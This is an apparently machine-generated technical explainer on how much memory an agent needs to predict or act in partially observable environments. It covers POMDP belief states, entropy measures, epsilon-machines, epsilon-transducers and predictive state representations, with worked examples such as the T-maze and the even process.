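# How much memory an environment demands of the agents acting in it

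## What does it mean for an environment to demand memory?

The memory demand of an environment is the least information an agent must carry from one moment to the next to predict or perform to a stated standard. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings at a time often has to act on something it saw earlier. A card player, for example, does better by remembering which cards have been played, while a thermostat can work from the present temperature alone.

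The usual small example is the T-maze. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped passage, on a square whose colour, blue or red, indicates whether the upper or the lower arm of the T holds a reward. It walks down a corridor to a junction, both of which look the same whichever colour it saw, and turns into one of the arms. To turn correctly every time, it needs to remember one yes-or-no fact, whether the square was blue or red, until it reaches the junction. Without that memory, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

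In the field's terms, the agent's moves in this maze are its actions, what it sees on each square is an observation, and the sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. The location of the reward is a hidden state, which is a variable of the environment that affects what happens next but that the current observation does not reveal. The agent's internal state is whatever it carries from one step to the next and bases its actions on. Its policy is the rule that turns its internal state and current observation into an action.

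Even when a policy can be defined over the whole history, an agent can apply it only to what it has kept. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a household agent that stocks up on toilet paper when the price drops below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. To keep that average exactly, the agent has to store twenty prices, because it must drop the oldest one each day. A simpler agent stores only the running average and uses it in place of the oldest price, so the two agents will sometimes buy on different days. Whether the memory demand is twenty numbers or one therefore depends on how closely the agent has to follow the original rule.

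### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six ingredients:

- a set S of states of the environment;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
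- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set Ω of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. But the agent sees only the observation o, not the state s.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the T-maze in which a state is the agent's position together with the reward's location, and all the corridor squares produce the same observation. A model that treats observations as states predicts that turning up at the junction finds the reward exactly half the time. In fact, turning up always finds the reward after a blue start and never after a red one. The model has merged two kinds of history that require different predictions,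 an error called aliasing.

What should an agent keep, if it cannot see the state? One answer is a probability for every state it might be in. This is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. (Some authors, the textbook's among them, use "belief state" for anything an agent remembers; here it always means the distribution.) If b is the old belief, the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

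b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each next state, given the old belief and the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the coloured square is right only 90% of the time. The agent starts from even odds and sees blue, the colour for "up". Nothing has moved yet, so the sum leaves the prior of 0.5 alone, and

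b′(up) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

In the corridor, each observation is as likely with the reward in one arm as in the other, so the factor O cancels and the belief stays at 0.9 until the agent reaches the junction. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the belief to about 0.99 if it were also blue, or return it to 0.5 if it were red.

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates the transition part of the formula. Four squares lie in a row, and only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, but the agent stays put if a wall blocks the way. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the other three squares, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over squares one, two and four is now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such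 move, it is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, even though every square it has been on looks the same.

### Why the belief state is enough, and why it may be too much

The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history. Because the environment is Markov, the past can affect future observations and rewards only through the present state, and the belief contains everything the history reveals about that state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same expected future reward. An agent can discard the history, update its belief at each step, and choose actions from the belief alone without reducing its expected reward.

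That argument shows that the belief state is sufficient, but not that an agent needs it. In a T-maze where the sign also displays its own reliability, which may be 60%, 75% or 90%, the agent can leave the start with any of six beliefs. The best turn still depends only on the colour, so the agent needs to remember one bit rather than the full belief. If there is a second such sign halfway down the corridor, the reliability matters again, since a red sign of 75% should override a blue one of 60% but not a blue one of 90%. What an agent can safely forget therefore depends on what it will encounter later. Allen and colleagues make the general point that agents can behave optimally without fully resolving the underlying state, as long as they retain enough for the best policy to be clear. Proving that an agent needs a particular piece of information takes a separate argument.

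### Entropy and mutual information

Talk of "one bit" has an exact meaning. The entropy of an uncertain quantity that takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Before the agent sees any sign, the reward is in either arm with probability 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit. After a sign of 90% reliability it is 0.47 bits: less uncertainty, but some.

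Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another, on average. Here the mutual information between the sign and the reward's location is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the sign were always right and 0 bits if the sign were no better than a coin flip.

### Three quantities that come apart

With these measures, we can distinguish the number of hidden states in an environment, the amount of information its past holds about its future, and the amount an agent must store. People often use one of these quantities in place of another.

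The number of hidden states sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the memory an agent needs. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a simulated robot arm that has to reproduce an expert's behaviour. An early probe reveals which of several possible hidden masses is present. The mass changes how the arm moves, but the expert makes the same choices whatever the mass. So while the arm is grasping, it needs exactly zero bits of memory, whether there are 4 possible masses or 512.

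The opposite case is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, which has only two hidden states. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent hears the tiger once, on the left, it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is better. Once the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, the belief is 0.97 and opening the other door is worth about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side has this lead of two, so the agent must track a lead with five possible values, from two on the left to two on the right. If listening is correct only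 65% of the time, the lead has to reach five and the agent must track eleven values, although the environment still has two hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no way to bound the size of the best such plan from the size of the problem.

The information that the past holds about the future is another distinct quantity. In *Synchronizing to the Environment*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) consider an agent that watches a stream of symbols. They describe the mutual information between the stream's past and its future, called the excess entropy, as the "cost of amnesia". If the agent suddenly loses track of the environment, the stream looks more random to it until it catches up, and the extra randomness, in bits, adds up to exactly the excess entropy.

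The agent may have to store more than this shared information, as the unreliable sign shows. The sign carries 0.53 bits about the arm, but to turn correctly 90% of the time the agent has to remember the sign's colour, which takes 1 bit because the two colours are equally likely. It can't store less by remembering only the accurate signs, because it can't tell them from the misleading ones. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) compares two simple sources of 0s and 1s. Optimal prediction takes about 0.92 bits of storage for both, but the past and the future share all 0.92 bits in one source and only 0.25 bits in the other, a wider gap than the sign's. For processes of this kind, the shared information never exceeds the storage needed, so it can serve as a lower bound, though sometimes a loose one.

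The amount of storage an agent needs also depends on its task. In a T-maze with eight corridor squares and a reliable sign, an agent that only has to turn correctly needs to remember only the sign's colour. It can ignore how far it has walked, because the junction looks different from the corridor. An agent that has to predict every next observation must also count squares to know when the junction will appear. Along the corridor, it must distinguish sixteen situations, eight squares for each of two colours, while the first agent must distinguish only two.

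The demand also changes over time, and it does not always match what the agent's current action requires. In another task from Li and colleagues, a robot sees at the start which side to grasp and which slot to use later, and then waits. The robot must hold 2 bits while it waits, even though waiting requires neither fact. It must hold 1 bit after the grasp and none once it has placed the object.

### States, bits and steps

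"How much memory" can mean a number of distinct internal states, a number of bits, or a length of history. By these measures, the plain T-maze requires two states, one bit, and a history spanning the whole corridor.

Counting the states an agent must tell apart is a suitable way to measure memory demand when success has to be guaranteed. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to software agents built on language models. In its example, an agent has explored a timezone bug and now only has to name the file to edit and say which of two date formats to return. Six possible histories lead to four different answers, so the agent needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits of memory to tell the four cases apart. No agent with less memory can guarantee success.

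Entropy gives an average instead, and the two measures differ when some cases are rare. If the T-maze's sign were red nine times out of ten, an agent would still need two internal states (one bit), but their entropy would be only 0.47 bits. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses entropy as a proxy for the length of a lossless encoding of the agent's state. Neither measure counts bytes on a machine, where a network may use thousands of numbers to store one bit.

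Length of history measures how far back the agent has to remember. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) define a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent steps on which its actions depend. In their version of the T-maze, this is the full episode, which lasts up to 1,500 steps. The best policy that sees only the current observation earns an expected return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 with memory. The agent needs to remember only one bit however long the episode is, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how much information the agent must store.

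One task can demand more bits of memory than another but over a shorter time. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the agent must repeat the observation from four steps ago. Each action depends on only one past observation, but the agent will need every observation later, so it has to hold four at once. If each observation is a coin flip, that takes 4 bits, which is four times what the T-maze demands, over a far shorter time.

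Length still matters in practice, because a long delay makes it harder to learn what to keep. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), which made the T-maze a test for learning agents, varied the corridor from 5 to 70 squares. Its recurrent network succeeded in every run up to 50 squares and then began to fail, although the task required "just one bit of information" at every length. Li and colleagues (2026) trained compact recurrent learners, and none of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits over 100 steps passed their test. Forgetting is a separate skill from retaining information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) joins T-mazes end to end, so that each new sign cancels the last and the agent has to overwrite its one bit at every corridor.

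### Where the question comes from

Three lines of research address this subject. Control theory contributed the problem of steering a system whose state the controller cannot fully see. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) treated this problem decades before research on learning agents took it up. Agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment theory that looks for statements true of any capable agent, contributed the question of whether competent behaviour requires a system to have a model of its world. The physics of complex processes began with a simpler situation, in which an observer watches a process without influencing it and groups together all the pasts that give the same predictions. These groups, called causal states, determine exactly how much a predictor has to remember when the process has no inputs.

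## How much memory does it take to predict a process one only watches?

When an observer only watches a stream of symbols, the history contains only the observations so far, and the task is to predict the rest of the stream as well as the complete history allows. The theory of causal states is called computational mechanics. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it grew out of methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in fluid turbulence.

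Forecasting complexity is the average amount of information a forecaster must store to make the best possible forecast. Peter Grassberger defined it in *Toward a Quantitative Theory of Self-Generated Complexity* (1986), though later authors gave it this name. In *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989), James Crutchfield and Karl Young showed how to construct the states that hold this information. In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Shalizi and Crutchfield set out the theory with full proofs.

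### Building the epsilon-machine

The construction assumes that the statistics of the process do not change over time and that the history reaches back indefinitely. It sorts all possible histories into classes. Two histories belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities to every future, of whatever length:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2), for all futures.

These classes are called the causal states. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event regularly follows another, and a causal state need not correspond to any physical part of the source.

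One way to find the classes is to sort histories by what they predict about the next symbol, then the next two, and so on. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, describe a source that emits two fair coin flips, then a 0 if the flips matched or a 1 if they differed, and then starts again. Sorting by the next symbol alone gives three classes: a 0 is certain, a 1 is certain, or both are equally likely. Sorting by the next two symbols splits the "equally likely" class into three. If the latest symbol was the first flip of a pair, the next two symbols must match if that flip was 0 and differ if it was 1. If a new pair is about to begin, all four combinations are equally likely. Looking further ahead splits nothing more, so this process has five causal states.

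The next step is to find the transitions. For each pair of causal states i and j and each symbol x, let

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(the process emits x and moves to state j | it is in state i).

The current causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state. Two histories in the same causal state give every future the same probability, including every future that begins with a symbol x. If x follows both histories, the extended histories therefore also give the same probabilities for what comes next, so they share a causal state too. An observer can thus update its state from the old state and the new symbol alone.

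The causal states and their transitions together form the epsilon-machine. If πᵢ is the fraction of time the process spends in state i over the long run, the statistical complexity is the entropy of these fractions:

Cμ = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

In the coin-flip source, the state at the start of a cycle has probability 1/3 and the other four states have probability 1/6 each, so the entropy of the state distribution is about 2.25 bits.

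### Why no predictor does better with less

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of sorting histories into states. They prove that no alternative predicts better, and that any alternative that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. Any alternative that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory has the same states, except perhaps for their labels.

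The optimality result follows almost directly from the definition of a causal state. A rival state depends only on the history, so it cannot contain more information about the future than the history does. A causal state gives the same predictions as the full history, so no rival state can predict better.

To see that the causal states are minimal, suppose that a rival state contains histories from two different causal states. Its prediction is then a blend of two distributions, and a blend of different distributions is always more uncertain than its components are on average. Merging causal states is a case of aliasing, and it makes prediction less accurate. A rival that predicts equally well can therefore split causal states but never mix them, except for histories with probability zero. The rival's state then determines the causal state, so the rival's states have at least as much entropy.

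Uniqueness follows from the same fact. Write R for the rival's state, S for the causal state, and H(R | S) for the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows S. Because R fixes S,

H(R) = H(S) + H(R | S).

If the rival stores no more than the causal states do, the last term must be zero. The causal state then determines the rival's state too, so the two sets of states correspond one to one.

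*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the epsilon-machine as an exact solution to the problem of minimal optimal prediction. The proof covers only states that are functions of the history, and a model that generates the process without predicting it can be smaller. The proof also assumes that the observer wants to predict futures of every length. As Shalizi and Crutchfield note, an observer interested only in the near future could merge states that differ only in the distant future. In the coin-flip source, predicting a single next symbol requires only the three coarse classes, which take 1.25 bits. But if an observer in the "equally likely" class then sees a 1, it cannot tell which class comes next, because it has not tracked the source's position in the cycle. To keep predicting each next symbol, it needs all five states, which take 2.25 bits.

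### Two processes that need the same storage

The two sources mentioned in the previous section are the even process and the golden mean process, both standard examples in this field. Each takes about 0.92 bits of memory to predict, but they differ greatly in how much information their past shares with their future.

The golden mean process emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, except after a 0, when it always emits a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. Its name comes from the golden ratio, which sets the rate at which the number of permitted sequences grows with length. The even process also chooses between 0 and 1 with equal probability, but whenever it chooses a 1, it emits another 1 immediately afterward. The number of 1s between any two 0s is therefore even, and may be zero.

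Each process has two causal states. In the golden mean process, they are "the last symbol was 1", when the next symbol is a toss-up, and "the last symbol was 0", when a 1 is certain. In the even process, what matters is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, when the next symbol is a toss-up, or odd, when a 1 is certain. In both cases, the process enters the "certain" state only from the "toss-up" state, half the time, and always leaves it at the next step. If p is the probability of the toss-up state, then 1 − p = p/2, so p = 2/3. The statistical complexity of both processes is

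Cμ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The golden mean process also illustrates the theorems. An observer who ignores the last symbol merges the two states and faces 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each new symbol, when 0.667 is achievable. An observer who remembers the last two symbols distinguishes three equally likely cases (11, 01 and 10). This takes 1.585 bits of memory and predicts no better than remembering only the last symbol.

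The 0.667 bits is the entropy rate, hμ, the uncertainty per symbol that remains however much the observer remembers. We compute it by averaging the uncertainty about the next symbol over the causal states. Both processes spend two-thirds of their time in the toss-up state, where the uncertainty is one bit, and the rest in the certain state, where it is zero, so both have an entropy rate of 2/3 bit.

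The processes differ in excess entropy, the mutual information between past and future. Crutchfield and Feldman compute it from the position of an observer who has only just begun to watch. If h(L) is the observer's average uncertainty about the L-th symbol after seeing the L − 1 symbols before it, then

E = [h(1) − hμ] + [h(2) − hμ] + [h(3) − hμ] + …

Each term is the extra uncertainty from having missed everything earlier. In the golden mean process, the observer has 0.252 bits of extra uncertainty about the first symbol. After that, the last symbol is all it needs, so every later term is zero and E ≈ 0.252 bits. In the even process, an observer who has seen only 1s cannot tell whether the latest 1 completes a pair, so the terms shrink gradually. They are 0.252, 0.208, 0.126, 0.104 and so on, halving every two symbols, and they sum to 0.918 bits.

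Published values for these examples vary a little. For the even process, Crutchfield and Feldman give 0.902 bits, a numerical estimate slightly below the exact value. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) sets the excess entropy equal to the statistical complexity in both processes, which is correct only for the even process.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the excess entropy never exceeds the statistical complexity. The difference, which later authors call crypticity, is

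Cμ − E = H(causal state now | entire future).

Crypticity is the uncertainty about the present state left for someone who sees the whole future but none of the past. In the even process, that person could count the 1s before the next 0. An odd count means the process is now in the odd state and an even count means the even state, so no uncertainty remains. In the golden mean process, if the next symbol is a 0, the last one must have been a 1. But two-thirds of the time the next symbol is a 1, which is equally likely to have come from either state. The process then continues the same way in both cases, so later symbols can't reveal which state it was. The crypticity is therefore 2/3 × 1 bit, or 0.667 bits. The observer still has to store this information, because the last symbol changes the probabilities for the next one, even when the last symbol can't be worked out from what follows.

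Markov order measures memory as a length, the smallest number of recent symbols that predict as well as the entire past. It is one for the golden mean process but infinite for the even process, where a window of only 1s, however long, does not show when the current run began.

*The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) shows how to find the Markov order from the diagram of an epsilon-machine. The method starts with the set of all causal states and tracks which remain possible after each symbol. In the golden mean process, either symbol leaves just one. In the even process, a 0 leaves one, but a run of 1s, however long, leaves both. Any such loop among sets of two or more states makes the Markov order infinite. A machine with n states has at most 2ⁿ − n − 1 such sets, which is also the largest finite order it can have. With two causal states, the order must therefore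 be one or infinite. The order depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. In their survey of epsilon-machines, James and colleagues found that infinite Markov order predominates even among processes with finite memory.

| | Golden mean process | Even process |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Statistical complexity (bits stored) | 0.918 | 0.918 |
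| Excess entropy (bits shared with the future) | 0.252 | 0.918 |
| Crypticity (bits) | 0.667 | 0 |
| Markov order (symbols) | 1 | infinite |

Processes that require the same storage can thus differ greatly in shared information and window length. Storing a window can also be very inefficient. An observer who keeps the last ten symbols of the even process stores about 7.6 bits on average, but predicts slightly worse, by about 0.008 bits per symbol, than one who stores 0.918 bits by tracking only whether the current run of 1s has even or odd length.

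### Finding the current state

An observer that knows the epsilon-machine but has just begun to watch does not know which causal state the process is in. Finding out is called synchronisation. The observer starts with the long-run probabilities π as its belief and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each symbol, as in the previous section but without actions. It has synchronised once it assigns probability 1 to one state.

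In the golden mean process, the observer learns the current causal state after one symbol. In the even process, it begins with probability 2/3 on the even state, and the first 0 reveals the state. Until then, each 1 switches the probability of the even state between 1/2 and 2/3. The chance that the observer has not yet seen a 0 halves every two symbols, and the average wait is 3⅓ symbols. While waiting, it must track whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s, which takes two internal states on top of the two causal states. Statistical complexity excludes these extra states because the observer never returns to them after synchronising. An agent that starts without a history may therefore need more internal states than the long-run figure suggests.

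For some processes, no finite sequence of observations reveals the state with certainty, but the observer converges on it exponentially fast. Crutchfield and Jurgens call this asymptotic synchronisation, as opposed to exact synchronisation, where a finite sequence is enough.

In *Synchronizing to the Environment*, Crutchfield and Feldman measure the difficulty of synchronising by adding up the observer's average uncertainty about the state at every step until it synchronises. The total is 0.918 bits for the golden mean process and about 3.17 for the even process, although both take the same amount of memory to predict. In their longer paper, they make the same comparison between repeating patterns of five symbols. Predicting any of these patterns takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of memory, enough to record the position in the cycle, but the total uncertainty is 4.07 bits for 11000, 4.87 for 10101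 and 5.27 for 10000. Synchronising takes longest for 10101, at an average of 3.2 symbols compared with 2.8 for 10000, even though 10000 has the higher total uncertainty.

Crutchfield and Feldman also work out what happens when an agent misjudges its environment's memory. Suppose it estimates the entropy rate by dividing the entropy of a block of L symbols by L, as if the symbols were independent. Once the block is long enough for synchronisation, the estimate is too high by E/L, where E is the excess entropy, because the agent mistakes structure for randomness. For example, a pattern that repeats every 16 symbols is perfectly predictable, but this method applied to blocks of 16 gives 4/16 = 0.25 bits per symbol. An agent that assumes synchronisation too early makes the opposite error and judges the environment more predictable than it is. If it did so after two symbols of the even process,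 it would subtract all of E from the block's entropy, divide by two and get 0.44 bits per symbol instead of 0.67.

The "cognitive agents" of Crutchfield and Jurgens observe a process without acting on it, using a fixed internal model that is normally the correct epsilon-machine. Crutchfield and Jurgens define the degree of meaning of an observation as −log₂ of the probability of the causal state it leads to. In the even process, a 1 that opens a pair leads to the rarer odd state and has 1.585 bits of meaning, while a 1 that closes a pair has 0.585 bits. Averaged over the causal states, the degree of meaning equals the statistical complexity. This follows directly from the definition of entropy, so it interprets statistical complexity but doesn't set a new limit on what an agent must store.

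Crutchfield and Jurgens also consider agents with the wrong model. If an agent uses the golden mean machine to follow the even process, it will eventually see two 0s in a row, which its model rules out. It then returns to its starting state and has to synchronise again. The paper does not cover how an agent acquires a model, so its results describe what a correct predictor holds but not whether a learner will come to hold it.

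### Few hidden states, infinitely many causal states

A source with a handful of hidden states can have infinitely many causal states. Crutchfield and Feldman give an example with three hidden states, A, B and C, which they call the simple nondeterministic source:

- From A, it emits a 0 and then stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability.
- From B, it either emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to C, with equal probability.
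- From C, it emits a 0 and moves to A or B, with equal probability.

After seeing a 1, the observer knows that the source is in C, but cannot tell from the 0s that follow whether it is in A or B. After n zeros, the probability of B is n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is half of that, which is 1/4 after one zero, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three. Each count of zeros gives a different prediction, so each is a separate causal state.

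Yet the storage needed is finite because long runs of 0s are rare. The statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits, but past and future share only about 0.147 bits. The number of states, the bits stored and the bits shared therefore differ widely for this process.

In other cases, the statistical complexity is infinite too. One example is a switch that keeps its position with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise flips, observed through a sensor that reports the position correctly with probability 0.9. If the observer believes with probability p that the switch is on, the possibility of a flip changes this belief to 0.8p + 0.1 before the next reading, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. After the reading, the belief is always above one half if the sensor reported "on" and below one half if it reported "off".

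The belief therefore records the entire history. Whether it is above or below one half reveals the latest reading. Given that reading, one can reverse the update to recover the previous belief, which reveals the reading before, and so on. No two histories lead to the same belief, and different beliefs give different probabilities for the next reading, so each history is its own causal state. A perfect predictor of this two-state switch has to store every reading it has seen.

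*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) explains that infinite sets of beliefs are typical of processes with finitely many hidden states, and traces this discovery to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. "Typical" here means typical among all such mathematical models, and the environments that agents actually meet may be a special selection from them. A companion paper, *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021), attributes the infinite sets to a predictor's inability to discard old information fast enough. With finitely many causal states, a predictor discards information about the past as fast as new information arrives, at the entropy rate. If it can discard information only more slowly, or not at all, as in the switch example, its memory has to keep growing.

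Because an infinite value does not distinguish one such process from another, Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast the statistical complexity diverges. They divide the space of beliefs into cells of width δ, treat each cell as one state, and compute the entropy C(δ) of the resulting finite set. As the cells shrink,

C(δ) ≈ dμ · log₂(1/δ),

and dμ is the statistical complexity dimension. Each halving of the cell width adds about dμ bits. With finitely many causal states, C(δ) stops growing and the dimension is zero.

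The dimension need not be a whole number. *Divergent Predictive States* includes a two-state model whose beliefs form a Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. If the probability is spread evenly over the pieces, using cells one-third as wide requires one more bit of memory, and the dimension of the set of beliefs is 1/log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63. This is also the statistical complexity dimension if different beliefs give different predictions. Beliefs that give the same predictions belong to the same causal state, so the observer need not distinguish them.

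Nearly perfect prediction may take very little memory even when perfect prediction takes an infinite amount. In the switch example, old readings soon have almost no effect on the observer's belief. An observer who keeps only the last two readings, which take at most 2 bits to store, is left with 0.775 bits of uncertainty about the next one. A predictor with unlimited memory would still have uncertainty equal to the entropy rate, which is at least 0.751 bits per reading, so remembering more could reduce the observer's uncertainty by at most 0.025 bits per reading.

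## How is memory demand defined when the agent acts?

When an observer can act, the probabilities of what it will see next depend on what it does as well as on its history. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) take the future actions as given and predict only the observations that follow from them. An epsilon-machine that treated actions as extra symbols in the stream would have to predict the agent's own choices as well as the environment's responses.

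### Causal states for an environment that responds

Histories now include actions again, and two of them are equivalent if they give future observations the same probabilities under every future sequence of actions:

P(future observations | future actions, history 1) = P(future observations | future actions, history 2), for all future actions.

The resulting classes are the causal states of the environment. A single action sequence is enough to separate two histories. In the T-maze, an agent that never leaves the corridor sees the same squares whether its start was blue or red. The two histories still belong to different causal states, because an agent that walks to the junction and turns up finds the reward after only one of them. The reward has to count as part of the observation, or the construction would merge two histories that call for different actions.

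The transitions now depend on the action. For causal states i and j, action a and observation o, let

Tᵢⱼ(o | a) is the probability that the environment produces o and moves to state j, given that it is in state i and the agent takes action a.

The current causal state, the action and the observation together determine the next causal state, for the same reason as in a process without inputs. The causal states and these transitions form the epsilon-transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield call the environment a channel, with actions as its inputs and observations as its outputs. They assume that the channel's statistics do not change over time and that later actions cannot affect earlier observations.

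The proof that these causal states are optimal, minimal and unique is much the same as for the epsilon-machine, except that a rival set of states now has to predict equally well under every action sequence. If it mixes histories from two causal states, it will predict worse under at least one sequence. The causal states therefore need the least memory of any equally good predictor, however the agent acts, but the amount they need depends on how it acts.

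### How the amount depends on the actions

An agent's actions influence how often the environment visits each causal state. If πₓ(i) is the long-run frequency of state i when the actions follow a random process X, the complexity in bits is

Cₓ = −Σ πₓ(i) log₂ πₓ(i).

A simple example is the delay channel, an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which each observation repeats the previous action. To predict the next observation, the agent has to remember only its last action. There are thus two causal states, and Cₓ is the entropy of a single action. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin needs 1 bit. An agent that chooses 0 nine times out of ten needs −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits, and one that always takes the same action needs 0 bits.

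Predictable behaviour does not always reduce the demand. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 still needs 1 bit in the delay channel, since its last action was 0 exactly half the time. In another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, the Odd NOT channel, what matters is whether the agent has chosen 1 an even or an odd number of times since it last chose 0. If the number is even, the observation copies the current action, and if it is odd, the observation is the opposite. The two environments demand these amounts of memory, in bits:

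| The agent's actions | Delay channel | Odd NOT channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.918 |
| 1 nine times out of ten, at random | 0.469 | 0.998 |
| 0 nine times out of ten, at random | 0.469 | 0.439 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 alternately | 1 | 1 |

In the Odd NOT channel, strict alternation demands more memory than random choice does.

The Odd NOT channel also complicates the idea of memory as a length of history, because the length needed depends on what the agent records. An agent that records only its actions, or only its observations, may have to look back arbitrarily far to find the last 0. An agent that records both needs only the latest step, because the count is now odd only if the last action and the last observation were both 1. Barnett and Crutchfield describe another environment that alternates between copying the action and reversing it. There, an agent with even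 an unlimited record of actions alone, or of observations alone, cannot tell which comes next, but it can tell from whether the latest action and observation matched.

To describe an environment by a single number, Barnett and Crutchfield take the supremum of Cₓ over all possible action processes, which is the largest value that some behaviour reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. They call this the channel complexity. It is 1 bit for both environments in the table. It is at most log₂ of the number of causal states, and less if no behaviour makes the environment visit its states equally often. For example, an environment that ignores the agent and emits the golden mean process has two causal states but a channel complexity of 0.918 bits.

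Thompson, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *Using quantum theory to simplify input-output processes*, interpret the channel complexity as the memory needed in the worst case. They explain the smaller figure, Cₓ, by considering an agent that tracks a very large number N of copies of the environment, all driven by the same kind of behaviour. This agent can store everything it needs in about N × Cₓ bits. An agent tracking a single copy of the delay channel therefore can't reduce its memory to 0.469 bits. It needs two internal states, and can save memory only by compressing many such records together.

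For some environments the mix of actions makes no difference. Thompson and colleagues describe a box that contains a coin and has two buttons. Each button turns the coin over with its own fixed probability, and the box then shows which side is up. The agent has to remember that side. By symmetry each side is up half the time, however often the agent presses each button, so the demand is always 1 bit. (The exception is when both buttons turn the coin over with probability one half, which leaves nothing worth remembering.)

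All these figures measure the memory needed to predict an environment. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to an agent's strategy, with observations as the inputs and actions as the outputs. In one example, an agent watches flips of a fair coin and announces whether each outcome matches the one from two flips earlier. Carrying out this strategy takes two bits of memory, although predicting the coin takes none.

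### States made of predictions

Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at a closely related construction starting from a different problem. The hidden states of a POMDP are hard to learn from data because the agent never sees them. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh propose describing a history by the predicted results of experiments the agent could carry out. A test is a finite sequence of actions and observations, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. Its prediction after a history h is the probability of observing o₁ and then o₂ if the agent takes a₁ and then a₂. A predictive state representation is a list of such predictions from which the agent can compute the prediction for every other test.

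In the float-reset problem, five squares lie in a row, and the agent starts on the rightmost. The action "float" moves it left or right with equal probability, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The action "reset" returns it to the rightmost square. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when it is already there, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a reset would give an observation of 1 is initially 1. It drops to 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four and 0.3125 after five or six, and keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed window of recent steps is enough to predict this probability exactly, because a long enough run of floats pushes the last reset out of the window.

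In *Predictive State Representations* (2004), Singh, James and Rudary arrange all the predictions in an infinite table called the system-dynamics matrix. Each row is a history h, each column is a test t, and each entry is the prediction P(t | h). They regard this matrix as the system itself, not a model of it, because it contains only the probabilities of things an agent can observe.

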